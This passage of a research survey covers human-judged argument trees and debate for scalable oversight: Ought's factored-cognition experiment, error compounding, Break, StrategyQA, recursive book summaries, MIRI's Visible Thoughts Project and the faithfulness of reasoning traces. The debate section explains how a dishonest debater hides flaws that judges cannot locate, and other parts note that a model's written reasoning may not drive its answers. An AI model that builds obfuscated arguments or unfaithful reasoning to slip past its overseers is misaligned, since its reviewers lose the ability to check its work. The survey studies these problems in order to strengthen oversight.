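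In the best setting, any one judge could veto a claim by giving it a credence below about 23%, because with seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest credence. This may have worked because the judges were too trusting on average. Their mean credence was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert considered the claim false, so a single very low credence was more informative than the average.

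The better evidence that stepwise judging works comes from the weakest step in each tree. At the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims. The judges therefore found a clearly bad step in about a third of the false arguments, but gave no such clear signal about the rest.

It's less clear that dividing the argument further helped. Depth 1 had an accuracy of 0.65 with its own best setting, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text, because the subclaims could take up 400 characters. Factored cognition depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones, which this experiment doesn't establish.

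The claims may also have been unusually well suited to the test. Ought told its experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support well, and the experts knew the purpose of the experiment. A few hundred characters can't support a claim that goes far beyond the text, so the claims stayed close to the content of the reviews. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought discarded judgments from those who said this had influenced them.

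### Why the judges disagreed

Judges often gave widely different credences to the same step. Some disagreement is normal even among people who see the whole argument. In Fang and colleagues' study, mathematicians who read whole proofs named the same first wrong step only about half the time. Ought's judges, in addition, often could not see the decisive information.

One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and referred to "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Various remarks in the review suggest this, for example that one of them is a college graduate, but they are spread through the text and hard to condense into a short rebuttal. Ought describes the pattern in probabilities. For a false claim $S$, a quotation $q$ and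 the full text $t$:

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6, \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who gave this claim 65% would have been wrong despite reasoning well from the quotations. One who gave it 30% might have suspected that "kids" was an insult. Neither could check, so their disagreement partly reflects how each guesses at what the quotations leave out.

In another false claim, the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer:

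- emphasizes the film's statements about how to interpret Chinese history
- emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism
- describes its politically charged reception
- expresses excitement that the film is spreading despite the ban

None of the subclaims establishes that the political statement was what the reviewer was glad to see spread, although together they seem to prove the claim. The reviewer was actually glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. A judge could in principle have noticed the gap by comparing the claim with the subclaims, but most of the relevant words were there and nothing drew attention to what was missing. The second expert couldn't point it out either, because no quotation from the review states that the argument skips a step.

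These two kinds of failure recur in Ought's review of its errors at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. The review lists nine false claims that passed, although the rates Ought reports for this setting imply eight. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine, and overly complex steps also contributed to eight.

Ought's method rejected 12 true claims for other reasons. For six of them, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. One review, for example, conveys approval of a film through a long paragraph about the indignities its heroine endures, and no sentence from that paragraph says much about the film's quality when quoted alone. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections.

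Research arguments have both problems. A reviewer who sees only "the probe scores 95% on the test set, so it detects falsehood" can't know that the false statements were longer than the true ones unless someone included that fact. Adding reviewers wouldn't help, since they would all lack it too.

### How errors on single steps compound

Under weakest-link scoring, a true claim survives only if the judges pass every one of its steps. Let $e$ be the chance that they wrongly fail a sound step. If such errors are independent, the share of sound arguments with $n$ steps that survive is

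$$R = (1-e)^n$$

Ought's trees averaged 4.2 steps, and half of the true claims survived at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. An error rate of about 15% per step would produce that result. Here is what happens to longer arguments:

| Error per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 52% survive | 4% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 61% |

At an error rate of 15% per step, the method would reject nearly every sound argument of 20 steps, which is not long for a research paper. The error rate would have to fall to about 3.4% for the method to accept half of these arguments.

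One might hope that the few long arguments that survive such strict checking are at least more trustworthy. The same model suggests otherwise. Suppose an unsound argument has exactly one bad step, which the judges miss with probability $m$. It survives with probability $m(1-e)^{n-1}$. If there are as many sound arguments as unsound ones, precision is

$$\frac{(1-e)^n}{(1-e)^n + m(1-e)^{n-1}} = \frac{1-e}{1-e+m}$$

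Precision does not depend on the number of steps. With $e$ at 15% and $m$ at 40% (an invented figure), it is 68% whether the argument has four steps or fifty, because each extra step removes sound and unsound arguments at the same rate.

Real errors are not independent. A vague root claim can cause errors at several steps at once, so errors compound less than the table suggests. However, scoring by the most doubtful judge adds another source of error. An average depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments. If judges mistakenly gave a sound step a credence below the threshold just 2% of the time, about 48% of sound trees would contain at least one such judgment. Hiring more judges would then raise that share, unless the project also changed the percentile.

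Multiplying the step probabilities, as OpenAI did with its reward model, can be stricter still. Four steps at 80% each pass a weakest-link test with a 50% threshold, but their product is 41%, which falls below it.

### Remedies and later tests

Ought proposed several changes, none of which it had tried:

- **Richer rebuttals.** A rebuttal could be a claim in the expert's own words, with quotations and a rebuttal of its own.
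- **Simpler steps in larger trees.** Each judge would have less to work out.
- **Better claims.** Several people would check that a root claim is clearly true or false before anyone builds a tree for it.
- **Better-prepared judges.** Ought suggested clearer instructions, more practice, and perhaps starting with arguments about arithmetic.

It also wanted future experimenters to fix the scoring rule in advance and have different people write the claims and the trees.

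I think richer rebuttals are the most promising change, because they would have let the second expert explain the gap in the China argument. Larger trees require more accurate judgments of each step. If a project replaces four steps with sixteen, the error rate per step has to fall from about 16% to about 4% to keep half of the sound arguments. Simpler steps may achieve that, but Ought's data don't show whether they do, since depth 2 did not clearly outperform depth 1.

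Ought doesn't appear to have published a rerun with these changes. When someone later asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure." Other groups have tested related ideas, mostly in debate, where two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge picks one. Debate judges usually see the whole exchange, which Ought's judges did not.

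OpenAI ran human debates in the second half of 2019, in parallel with Ought's work. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that early debates did not work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. They also found that 250 characters were too few to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts. Dishonest debaters exploited this by later claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

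The team did try something close to richer rebuttals, letting debaters object to an argument in their own words, including to its overall structure. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a further rule for arguments whose claims are all true but misleading together. Each round includes the question of which overall answer the claims support, and an honest debater can choose to argue about that. This would address the China example directly. But the rule was for expert debaters answering physics questions, and no one compared it with quotation-only rebuttals on Ought's task.

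These debates revealed a harder version of the compounding problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few flaws that neither side can locate. For example, suppose mathematicians can prove that a huge number is not prime but can't factor it. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. In more realistic physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to favor the honest side. Ought's judges were far less precise, since their credences for a single step could differ widely.

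*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules to deal with this. One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. To win, the prover has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither system can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

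The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. The guarantee for honest provers covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this restriction natural for fuzzy human judgments, since people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise parts. They proved their result mathematically and did not test it with people. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

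Checking the claims first matters because, if the reference answers are unreliable, an experimenter can't tell a judge's mistake from a wrong label. In Ought's experiment, doubtful root claims contributed to three of the false positives and five of the false negatives. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers debates about code, logic and mathematics, also reports that machine-generated labels often misidentified the correct answers. The researchers improved the labels for one dataset and abandoned others.

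Later systems also give the judge more to read, which addresses the problem in the activists example more directly than anything on Ought's list. *Factored Verification* (2023) has a language model split a summary into claims and check each one against the source material, then multiplies the probabilities. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys model judges that look for more evidence when what they have doesn't settle a point. Such a judge could have searched for the activists' ages.

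Ought withheld the review from its judges to test factored cognition. A project that records alignment researchers' judgments has no such reason to withhold the rest of the argument. Its reviewers could still mark one step at a time with the paper and the data open.

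## Break, StrategyQA and book summaries: human decompositions collected at scale

Ought never reported training a model on Mosaic's open-ended trees. In 2020 and 2021, three other projects collected enough human data on decomposed tasks to train models by giving people fewer decisions to make. For Break and StrategyQA, people broke down questions that need only a few steps. For OpenAI's book summaries, a program split the books, and people only wrote and compared summaries.

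### Break: splitting a question by its wording

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, took questions about text, images and databases from ten existing datasets and paid people to split them. In their notation, a decomposition is a numbered list. Each step performs one of 13 operations, and "#1" stands for the result of step 1. The question "Who are the authors who have more than 500 papers?" becomes:

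1. Return authors. (This selects a set.)
2. Return papers of #1. (This finds what belongs to each member of the set.)
3. Return the number of #2 for each of #1. (This counts papers author by author.)
4. Return #1 where #3 is more than 500. (This keeps the authors whose count is high enough.)

The operations resemble database commands, but workers wrote them in English. The workers saw only the question, not the text, image or database that contained the answer. They could use only words from the question, 66 function words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps.

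Sixty-four workers qualified for Break by correctly splitting at least eight of ten test questions. Experts then reviewed over 9,000 decompositions and kept only workers who were right at least 90% of the time. The finished dataset has 83,978 decompositions. Workers earned $0.40 for each, or about $12 an hour, which implies two minutes per question. At those rates, the full dataset took about $34,000 and 2,800 hours, not counting the experts' time.

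The experts who wrote the guidelines also checked a random sample of 500 decompositions and judged 97.4% correct. One of the incorrect ones was for a question about private institutions founded after 1990, where the worker's steps returned institutions that were either private or founded after 1990. The experts did not test whether a second worker would have chosen the same steps, but this matters little here because the steps largely follow from the wording of the question.

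Wolfson and colleagues measured the effect of decomposition on 2,765 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks for the daughter's name in a sitcom whose mother was played by the actor who played Professor Sprout in Harry Potter. Searching for the whole question may not find the sitcom, because the question doesn't name it. With a decomposition, the system finds the actor first, then adds the actor's name to the next step and searches again. A question-answering model then reads the original question and the ten best paragraphs. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

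| What the system searched for | Found both paragraphs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 46.3% | 43.3 |
| Each noun phrase in the question | 40.8% | 41.2 |
| Steps from a rule-based program | 40.3% | 42.6 |
| Steps from a model trained on Break | 52.5% | 49.3 |
| Steps written by people | 59.2% | 52.4 |

Searching with the noun phrases or the rule-based steps did worse than searching with the original question, so searching several times does not explain the gain. Steps from the model trained on Break gained six points, compared with nine for the human steps, although only 54 of 100 sampled decompositions from the model were right. So training on human decompositions taught a model to split new questions usefully.

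The benefit came from finding the right text. When the system also followed the human steps one at a time to work out the answer, it scored only 44.6, partly because the program could not carry out some operations.

### StrategyQA: steps that the wording does not reveal

Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected 2,780 yes-or-no questions, most of which leave the reader to work out the steps needed to answer them. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the reader has to think of comparing the dates of Aristotle's life with the date the laptop was invented. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" takes the same steps, but its wording makes clear what to look up.

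People who write questions about a passage tend to reuse its words, and people who write many questions fall into patterns. The researchers therefore gave each writer only the title of a popular Wikipedia page (such as "silk"), a short description, and the answer the question should have. The writer wrote the question and listed the facts needed to answer it. Software rejected a question if at least four of five existing models got it right, or if all three models in a second group did. The researchers kept retraining the second group on the questions collected so far, so a writer couldn't reuse the same trick for long. These filters removed 3,305 questions, more than the project kept.

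Another worker, who could see the answer and the writer's facts, then split each question into steps and named a Wikipedia page that should contain the answer to each step. Having to name a page discouraged steps that nobody could look up, such as listing everything Aristotle used. Three more workers searched Wikipedia and attached paragraphs that answered each step. They marked steps that needed no evidence, such as comparing two dates, as operations. A complete example cost $4, ten times as much as a decomposition in Break, and the whole dataset cost about $11,000.

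Knowing the answer makes a question easier to split into steps, but the resulting decomposition is a less faithful record of how someone would find the answer. Experts judged that 11% of a sample of decompositions might depend on knowing the answer.

When two workers each broke the same 50 questions into steps, they used the same strategy for 44 of them. People working unaided would probably agree less often, since the task normally showed workers the writer's facts. But when the researchers answered 100 questions and rarely looked at the decompositions, their explanations still matched the recorded strategy 86% of the time. People seem to agree well on how to break down questions this short.

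The researchers used RoBERTa, a small language model they had first trained on related questions, to test how much the decompositions helped. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 53.9% on the 490 test questions, and people scored 87% on the sample they answered.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 63.6% |
| Paragraphs found by searching for the question | 63.6% |
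| Paragraphs found by searching for the human steps | 62.0% |
| Paragraphs that people had matched to the steps | 70.7% |
| Those paragraphs and the human decomposition | 72.0% |

Giving the model the matched paragraphs raised accuracy by seven points, and adding the decomposition raised it by only 1.3 more, or about six questions. Searching with the human steps found 28% of the right paragraphs instead of 17%, but that was still too few to help.

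Geva and colleagues also trained a model to write decompositions. Its steps were well-formed, but its strategy was often wrong. For the question of whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, its steps were to find the sea's maximum depth, find how deep a lifeboat can dive, and compare the two. It had learned that comparing two quantities is a common strategy, but not when to use it. This was a small model trained on 2,290 questions, so a larger one might have done better. A dataset of research decompositions could lead to the same failure if it recorded good plans but not why they suited the problem.

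### Book summaries: a program does the splitting

OpenAI's project began with a task that people could not supervise cheaply. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe how they divided the work:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, usually around 200 of them.
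2. A model summarizes each passage.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The process repeats, usually for two more levels, until one summary covers the whole book.

At each level, the model also receives earlier summaries from that level, which give it some of the story so far. In the general version of this method, a model would learn both to split a task and to combine the answers. Here the split was fixed, so the model only had to learn to summarize, and every task in the tree had the same form.

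At each level, labelers wrote summaries of the text (demonstrations) and chose the better of two model-written summaries (comparisons), considering accuracy, coherence and coverage of what mattered. The model learned first by imitating the demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on the comparisons.

Above the lowest level, the text being summarized was a series of earlier summaries, normally written by a model. Labelers judged each new summary against that text, not the book, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could get a good rating.

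Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which brought the time for each comparison to under two minutes, including reading. Across the tree, a demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, people who read the whole book could have written at most 2,000 summaries. At 13 hours per book, that implies up to about 26,000 hours.

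Once the model was reasonably good, collecting comparisons was a better use of time than collecting demonstrations. On single passages, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone, and each comparison took about a third as long to collect as a demonstration. An alignment project might ask researchers for written examples first, then ask them to judge a model's work once it is passable.

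Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the model's work on any single task in the tree, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than those written by people.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and described a marriage proposal. The next level of summarization starts from that summary, so it is unlikely to correct the mistake. Summaries also lose other information. For example, the summary of a passage in a mystery may leave out a minor-looking clue whose importance becomes clear only later.

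Extra training on the upper levels did not solve this. A model trained on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and the one summary above them, did about as well as a model trained on the whole tree. The last and largest model trained on whole trees was worse than the one before it, and the team could not explain why. They did find that labelers agreed less when the summaries they were given were incoherent, which made labels from the upper levels less reliable.

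Training at the bottom of the tree carried over to the top, which is useful because labels are cheapest to collect at the bottom. This transfer probably depended on every level posing the same kind of task. In research, checking a calculation and deciding which experiment to run require different skills, so training on the first may do little to improve the second.

The fixed split also means the summary data contains no human decisions about how to divide a problem. Break's workers made such decisions, but mostly followed the wording of the question. StrategyQA's question writers had the most freedom, because they had to think of the strategy themselves, but their dataset is by far the smallest of the three. Alignment researchers would have to choose a strategy for problems that take weeks, so the low prices of these projects are a poor guide to what the researchers' decompositions would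 cost.

### Whether later models still gain from them

By the end of 2022, the case for training on Break's decompositions was weak. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of model on questions from Break and supplied the relevant text, so the models didn't have to search for it. None of their methods for adding the human decompositions did significantly better than training on questions and answers alone. The decompositions helped models that had no training on the task, but training on a few hundred ordinary examples was enough to do better. Wei and colleagues conclude that models can learn to split such questions implicitly. The gain in the Break study came from better searches, so their result doesn't contradict it.

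Larger models needed even less. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 14 worked examples in the prompt of a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. On 300 StrategyQA questions, the model scored 79% when it answered directly, 87% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 88% when it wrote and answered subquestions in one pass. The last two scores differ by three questions, so splitting the question added almost nothing to accuracy over ordinary reasoning.

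In another version, the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, much as Ought's participants did. Accuracy on StrategyQA fell to 83%, but the written steps had more influence on the answer. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time on average over four datasets, compared with 9.6% for ordinary reasoning. Checking the steps, as process supervision does, is of little use if the model would give the same answer without them.

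*Transforming Questions and Documents for Semantically Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a search system in which general-purpose models such as GPT-4o split questions using only instructions, without labeled decompositions. Human decompositions are therefore no longer necessary for such questions, though they might still help.

Models still have difficulty combining the answers, a weakness Press and colleagues found in 2022. *Omanic* (2026) reports that even when models had answered every component question correctly, they got only about 60% of the multi-step questions right when answering directly. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a related dataset improved its performance, but the experiment compared the model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from human-written steps.

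## MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project: paying writers to record their thinking

Break's workers wrote down how they would split a question, but not how they came up with the split. In November 2021, MIRI offered to pay writers for text adventures of about 1,000 steps in which they wrote down the thoughts behind each passage before writing the passage itself.

In a text adventure, a dungeon master invents the world and describes what is happening, and a player types what the main character does. Programs such as AI Dungeon already used a language model as the dungeon master, but nobody knew how the model arrived at its text. MIRI hypothesized that models would become easier to understand, and perhaps more capable, if they learned to write out thoughts as they produced the story. An operator could then read the thoughts, which the player would not see, and edit them to change the story.

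MIRI chose text adventures because English paragraphs were among the things that models of the time wrote best. It also expected that an unusually introspective author could explain why they would write a particular passage next. But the choice limits what one could learn about research from the data, because a dungeon master decides what is true in the story, while a researcher has to find out. The dungeon master's thoughts would include plenty of planning and checking for consistency, but little about whether evidence supports a conclusion.

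### One annotated step

MIRI's announcement includes the opening of a story about zombies attacking a magical academy. The table gives one step from it, shortened and reworded. "Prota" is the protagonist, who arrived the night before and has just heard a shout on the way to breakfast with a roommate, Lior.

| Part of the step | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Lior has had the tour and met the other students, so he will know who is shouting. | Reasoning about the fictional world |
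| Thought | (The shout should introduce the premise of the story.) | Reasoning about the story as a story |
| Thought | [Morven is a Fire mage.] | A fact to remember later |
| Thought | Morven is attacking a zombie. Lior doesn't know that, so he will worry about a fire. | Reasoning about the fictional world |
| Prompt | Lior says it sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to burn. | What the player reads |
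| Action | Should we go and look? | What the player types |
| Thought | Prota is talking to Lior. | Interpreting the action |
| Outcome | You ask Lior whether you should go and look. | The action retold as part of the story |

The player reads only Lior's remark. The thoughts show that the dungeon master knows about the zombie, has worked out that Lior does not, and has chosen Lior's words accordingly.

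MIRI calls the unmarked thoughts "Watsonian" and the thoughts in round brackets "Doylist", after Watson, who narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories, and Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote them. If you asked why Holmes and Watson met a thief in an alley, Watson would say that the thief was coming back from the pub, while Doyle would say that the characters were stuck and needed a new clue.

Curly brackets marked a fourth kind of thought, in which the dungeon master notices that the story has no obvious way forward and backs up to rethink it. This would be the most useful kind in a record of research, since researchers usually leave it out of their papers. But MIRI made these thoughts optional, and in its later instructions for writers it said only that they come up less often.

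### Thoughts that come before the text

MIRI distinguished visible thoughts, which have to "play an active role in constructing the output", from explanations, which account for text that already exists. The two are hard to tell apart by reading them. For example, "Lior will worry about a fire" would read the same whether it was the reason the author wrote Lior's remark or a justification the author made up afterwards.

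The order also matters for training. MIRI's initial idea was to train a model in two modes. One mode reads the recent history of the story and predicts the next thought, and the other reads the history plus that thought and predicts the next prompt. Each mode learns by minimising its own loss:

$$L_{\text{thought}} = -\log P(\tau_t \mid h_t), \qquad L_{\text{prompt}} = -\log P(p_t \mid h_t, \tau_t)$$

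Here $h_t$ is the recent history, $\tau_t$ is the author's thought, and $p_t$ is the author's prompt. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to what the author wrote. The second mode takes the thought as input first, so the thought can influence the prompt.

However, these formulas don't force the model to use the thought, and it can ignore the thought if the history alone makes the prompt easy to predict. Several people objected to the plan for this reason, and one pointed out that a model could produce the thoughts and the story through unrelated mechanisms. MIRI intended to check whether the model used the thoughts by editing them. For example, if someone changes Morven from a Fire mage to a healer, Lior should stop worrying about fire. Radhakrishnan and colleagues later ran the same kind of test by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning.

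Human authors can also write thoughts that have little to do with the text. The two people who wrote MIRI's sample run guarded against this by taking turns. One wrote an action, the other wrote a thought, and the first then wrote the next prompt. Since neither wrote a prompt from their own thought, they noticed at once when a thought left too much open. A research group could do something similar by giving a colleague the notes up to some decision and asking them to guess what the researcher did next. MIRI's later instructions allowed one person to write everything, which is easier to organise but loses this check.

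Several people suggested that it would be cheaper to pay authors to annotate stories they had already written. One person who had tried adding thoughts to finished text found it much harder than writing down their own thoughts first and then the resulting prompt. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that recording thoughts afterwards may save less effort than expected.

Another proposal was to measure how far the thoughts could be trusted. One team would invent new thoughts for a run without seeing the originals, and judges would try to identify the originals. If they couldn't, readers couldn't recognise genuine thoughts in the rest of the dataset either. MIRI does not report having tried this.

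Even honest thoughts leave out some of the reasoning. In one example from MIRI's instructions, the dungeon master decides in the thoughts that a magical creature will appear, but only the prompt specifies a centaur. A short note after the prompt then records that the forest contains centaurs, but nothing in the record explains why the dungeon master chose one. The instructions allow this omission because the thoughts have to include only what the dungeon master needs to write a clear and interesting prompt.

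### What MIRI offered to pay

MIRI expected each step to contain about 250 words of thoughts, a prompt of about 50 words and a player action of 2 to 20 words. That makes roughly 300 words a step and 300,000 words a run. It estimated that a skilled author would need two months for a run. The prices per step, word and month in this table follow from those figures:

| | First 10 runs | Next 100 runs |
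|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Per run | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Per step | $20 | $10 |
| Per word | 6.7 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Per author-month | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Even the lower rate of $10 a step was 25 times what Break paid for a decomposition and 2.5 times what StrategyQA paid for a complete example. A Visible Thoughts step was much longer and had to fit a story that one author might work on for months.

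MIRI guessed that a hundred runs, about 30 million words in total, would take 20 author-years. At two months per run, they would take just under 17 years, so the estimate includes some slack. The $1 million works out at $50,000 per author-year, but the writers would not have received all of it, because MIRI wanted one person or team to organise the work, spend part of the money on producing the runs and keep the rest as a prize.

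To meet the two-month estimate, which allows about 330 working hours, an author would have to write quickly, at about 900 words an hour or one step every 20 minutes. At that speed, $10 a step pays $30 an hour, and an author who works half as fast earns $15. MIRI has not published how long its writers took, and it said at the outset that it did not know how much skill the work required.

One critic thought the pay was too low for skilled writers. They said most publications pay 6 to 10 cents a word, and that writing thoughts for a dataset would neither advance a writer's career nor fulfill an ambition. By that standard, the first ten runs paid an ordinary rate and the next hundred paid about half that. Another person offered to play the dungeon master for $1 a step because it sounded like fun. Alignment researchers probably wouldn't enjoy annotating their own work as much, so low offers from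 hobbyists are weak evidence of what researchers would charge.

### Long runs or short ones

A researcher at EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, objected to the length of the runs. Models of the time could process only about 2,048 tokens at once, or about five steps of the length MIRI planned. The researcher expected many short, varied runs to train a better model than a few long ones. Short runs would also be easier to collect, since more people can write 60 pages than 600 and less work is lost when a writer quits.

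MIRI replied that long runs are easier to write per step. An author with 1,000 steps can pick a premise and make things up along the way, while a 100-step version of the zombie story would probably end soon after the plot started. MIRI also didn't want to build the limits of 2021 models into the data. The facts in square brackets were partly meant to address those limits, as long-range notes from which a model might learn to write reminders to itself. But MIRI agreed to pay for complete shorter runs in proportion to their length, and its later instructions asked for "a few hundred to a thousand" steps.

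MIRI was right that models would soon process much longer texts. The EleutherAI researcher's practical argument still seems stronger, because it takes a long time to learn whether a format works when each contributor must write hundreds of pages. Another researcher advised MIRI to begin with a small number of short examples, since in their experience the benefit of further training grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. By that rule, going from one run to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. MIRI had said it might test fewer or shorter runs first, but it has not reported such a test.

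Others questioned the even spacing of the thoughts. Real dungeon masters plan a lot in advance, respond to many of the player's actions with little thought, and think hard at a few critical points. A format with thoughts at every step may miss this pattern or encourage padding. Research effort is probably just as uneven, so a fixed amount of writing per step would be a poor way to record it.

### From prizes to payment by the step

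MIRI first tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021. It thought models trained on such data might become more capable, and its policy was to try such projects in private before making them public. Work went too slowly, and other groups were publishing related results, so MIRI opened the project to everyone.

By 19 January 2022, MIRI had accepted its first partial run. The run had 266 steps, about a quarter of the planned length, and earned its team $5,320 at $20 a step. It would be about 80,000 words long if its steps were the planned size. The team was still extending the run, and MIRI shared it as an example for other writers. So at least one team could do the task to MIRI's satisfaction within about two months of the announcement.

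The project later moved towards hiring individual writers. Under the terms on its project page, MIRI paid applicants $100 for six to eight trial steps and a short plan of the story. If reviewers liked them, the applicant received detailed feedback and $50 for five more steps. Writers who passed both rounds got a contract at $10 a step. MIRI could modify and reuse their work without naming them.

MIRI also advertised outside the alignment field. WritersWeekly published a listing for freelance writers, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the popular blog Astral Codex Ten shared the offer with its readers in *Open Thread 262*. MIRI had originally hoped an outside organiser would find and coordinate the writers, but its own reviewers were now selecting and coaching them.

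On 14 March 2023, MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set the rate for all new runs at $10 a step. Runs it had approved for full production before January 2023 kept their old rate until completion, which implies that some were still unfinished. On 12 October 2023, MIRI stopped recruiting writers.

MIRI's announcement gives the project's closing date as 31 May 2024, but the project page gives 31 May 2023. The 2023 date is probably a typing error. The project page lists the closure after the October 2023 notice about recruitment, and MIRI would have had no reason to suspend recruitment for a project it had already shut down. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 May, also announces that MIRI "is shutting down" the project and thanks the writers for two and a half years of contributions, which matches the time from November 2021 to May 2024.

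### What came of it

MIRI has not published the number of runs it received. It doesn't appear to have released the dataset or reported training any model on it. The public material consists of samples, including the 266-step partial run. MIRI says "many writers" contributed, so it probably has much more text than it has shown.

The dataset seems never to have reached a size that MIRI considered useful. MIRI explained the closure by saying that data it could have used in 2022 might no longer be useful if it arrived more than two years later. The EleutherAI researcher had offered to train the models for free, so a lack of help with training was not the obstacle.

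MIRI had hoped to get a new type of dataset for training models to show more of their inner workings, and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it. It concluded that "neither hope played out" and that the field had moved on in the meantime. The second hope mattered beyond this project because MIRI believed that a shortage of people who could run projects without constant supervision was holding back much of its work. It expected to offer a job to anyone who ran this project well.

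Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, said from the beginning that he personally had little hope for alignment plans that depend on AI systems having thoughts humans can read. But he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted evidence on how far such thoughts were possible. Soares also thought GPT-3 might be unable to use the data at all and that a later model might be needed.

The closure is evidence of how hard it is to collect human-written thoughts. MIRI had a budget of $1.2 million and an audience that included many willing volunteers, but it did not get a usable dataset in time. Since MIRI reported no training experiment, the closure is not evidence about whether models can learn from such thoughts, which other studies have tested.

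Models began to write out their reasoning anyway. In January 2022, two months after the announcement, Google researchers reported that large models solved reasoning problems better when prompted to write intermediate steps. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team were producing long reasoning traces before their answers, though OpenAI hid part of its model's trace from users. Around that time, a reader of MIRI's announcement credited Soares with foreseeing that visible thoughts might make models more capable, but doubted that these models had learned to reason from texts annotated with thoughts. That doubt is partly a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained o1. These models provide only part of what MIRI wanted, because a trace can help a model reach the right answer without resembling the thoughts of a person doing the same work.

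## Whether models learn to reason from what people write or say while thinking

MIRI closed its Visible Thoughts Project without reporting a training experiment. Other researchers have since trained a model on people's accounts of how they solve problems, and it learned far less from 50 expert solutions than from 50 traces by another model. But people usually write such accounts after solving the problem, and psychologists have long argued that what people say about their thinking depends on when and how someone asks.

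### What people can report about their own thinking

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report little beyond what they are paying attention to at the moment. Someone who does mental arithmetic in words can say those words aloud with little effect on the calculation. Someone who pictures a rotating shape has to find words for it first, which takes longer but should leave the order of their thoughts unchanged. Asking people to explain their thinking changes it, because they look for reasons they would not otherwise have considered. Experimenters who want to record thought therefore tell people to say whatever comes to mind without explaining it.

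*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud took longer but had almost no effect on how well people did, while explaining their thinking improved their performance. So asking researchers to explain every step might improve their reasoning but make the record a less accurate account of how they normally work.

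People also invent reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the shoppers never paid attention to the position, so they couldn't report it and guessed at a plausible reason. Delay makes this worse, because people forget what they were thinking and reconstruct it. A researcher who writes up the week's decisions on Friday could reconstruct the reasons for them without noticing.

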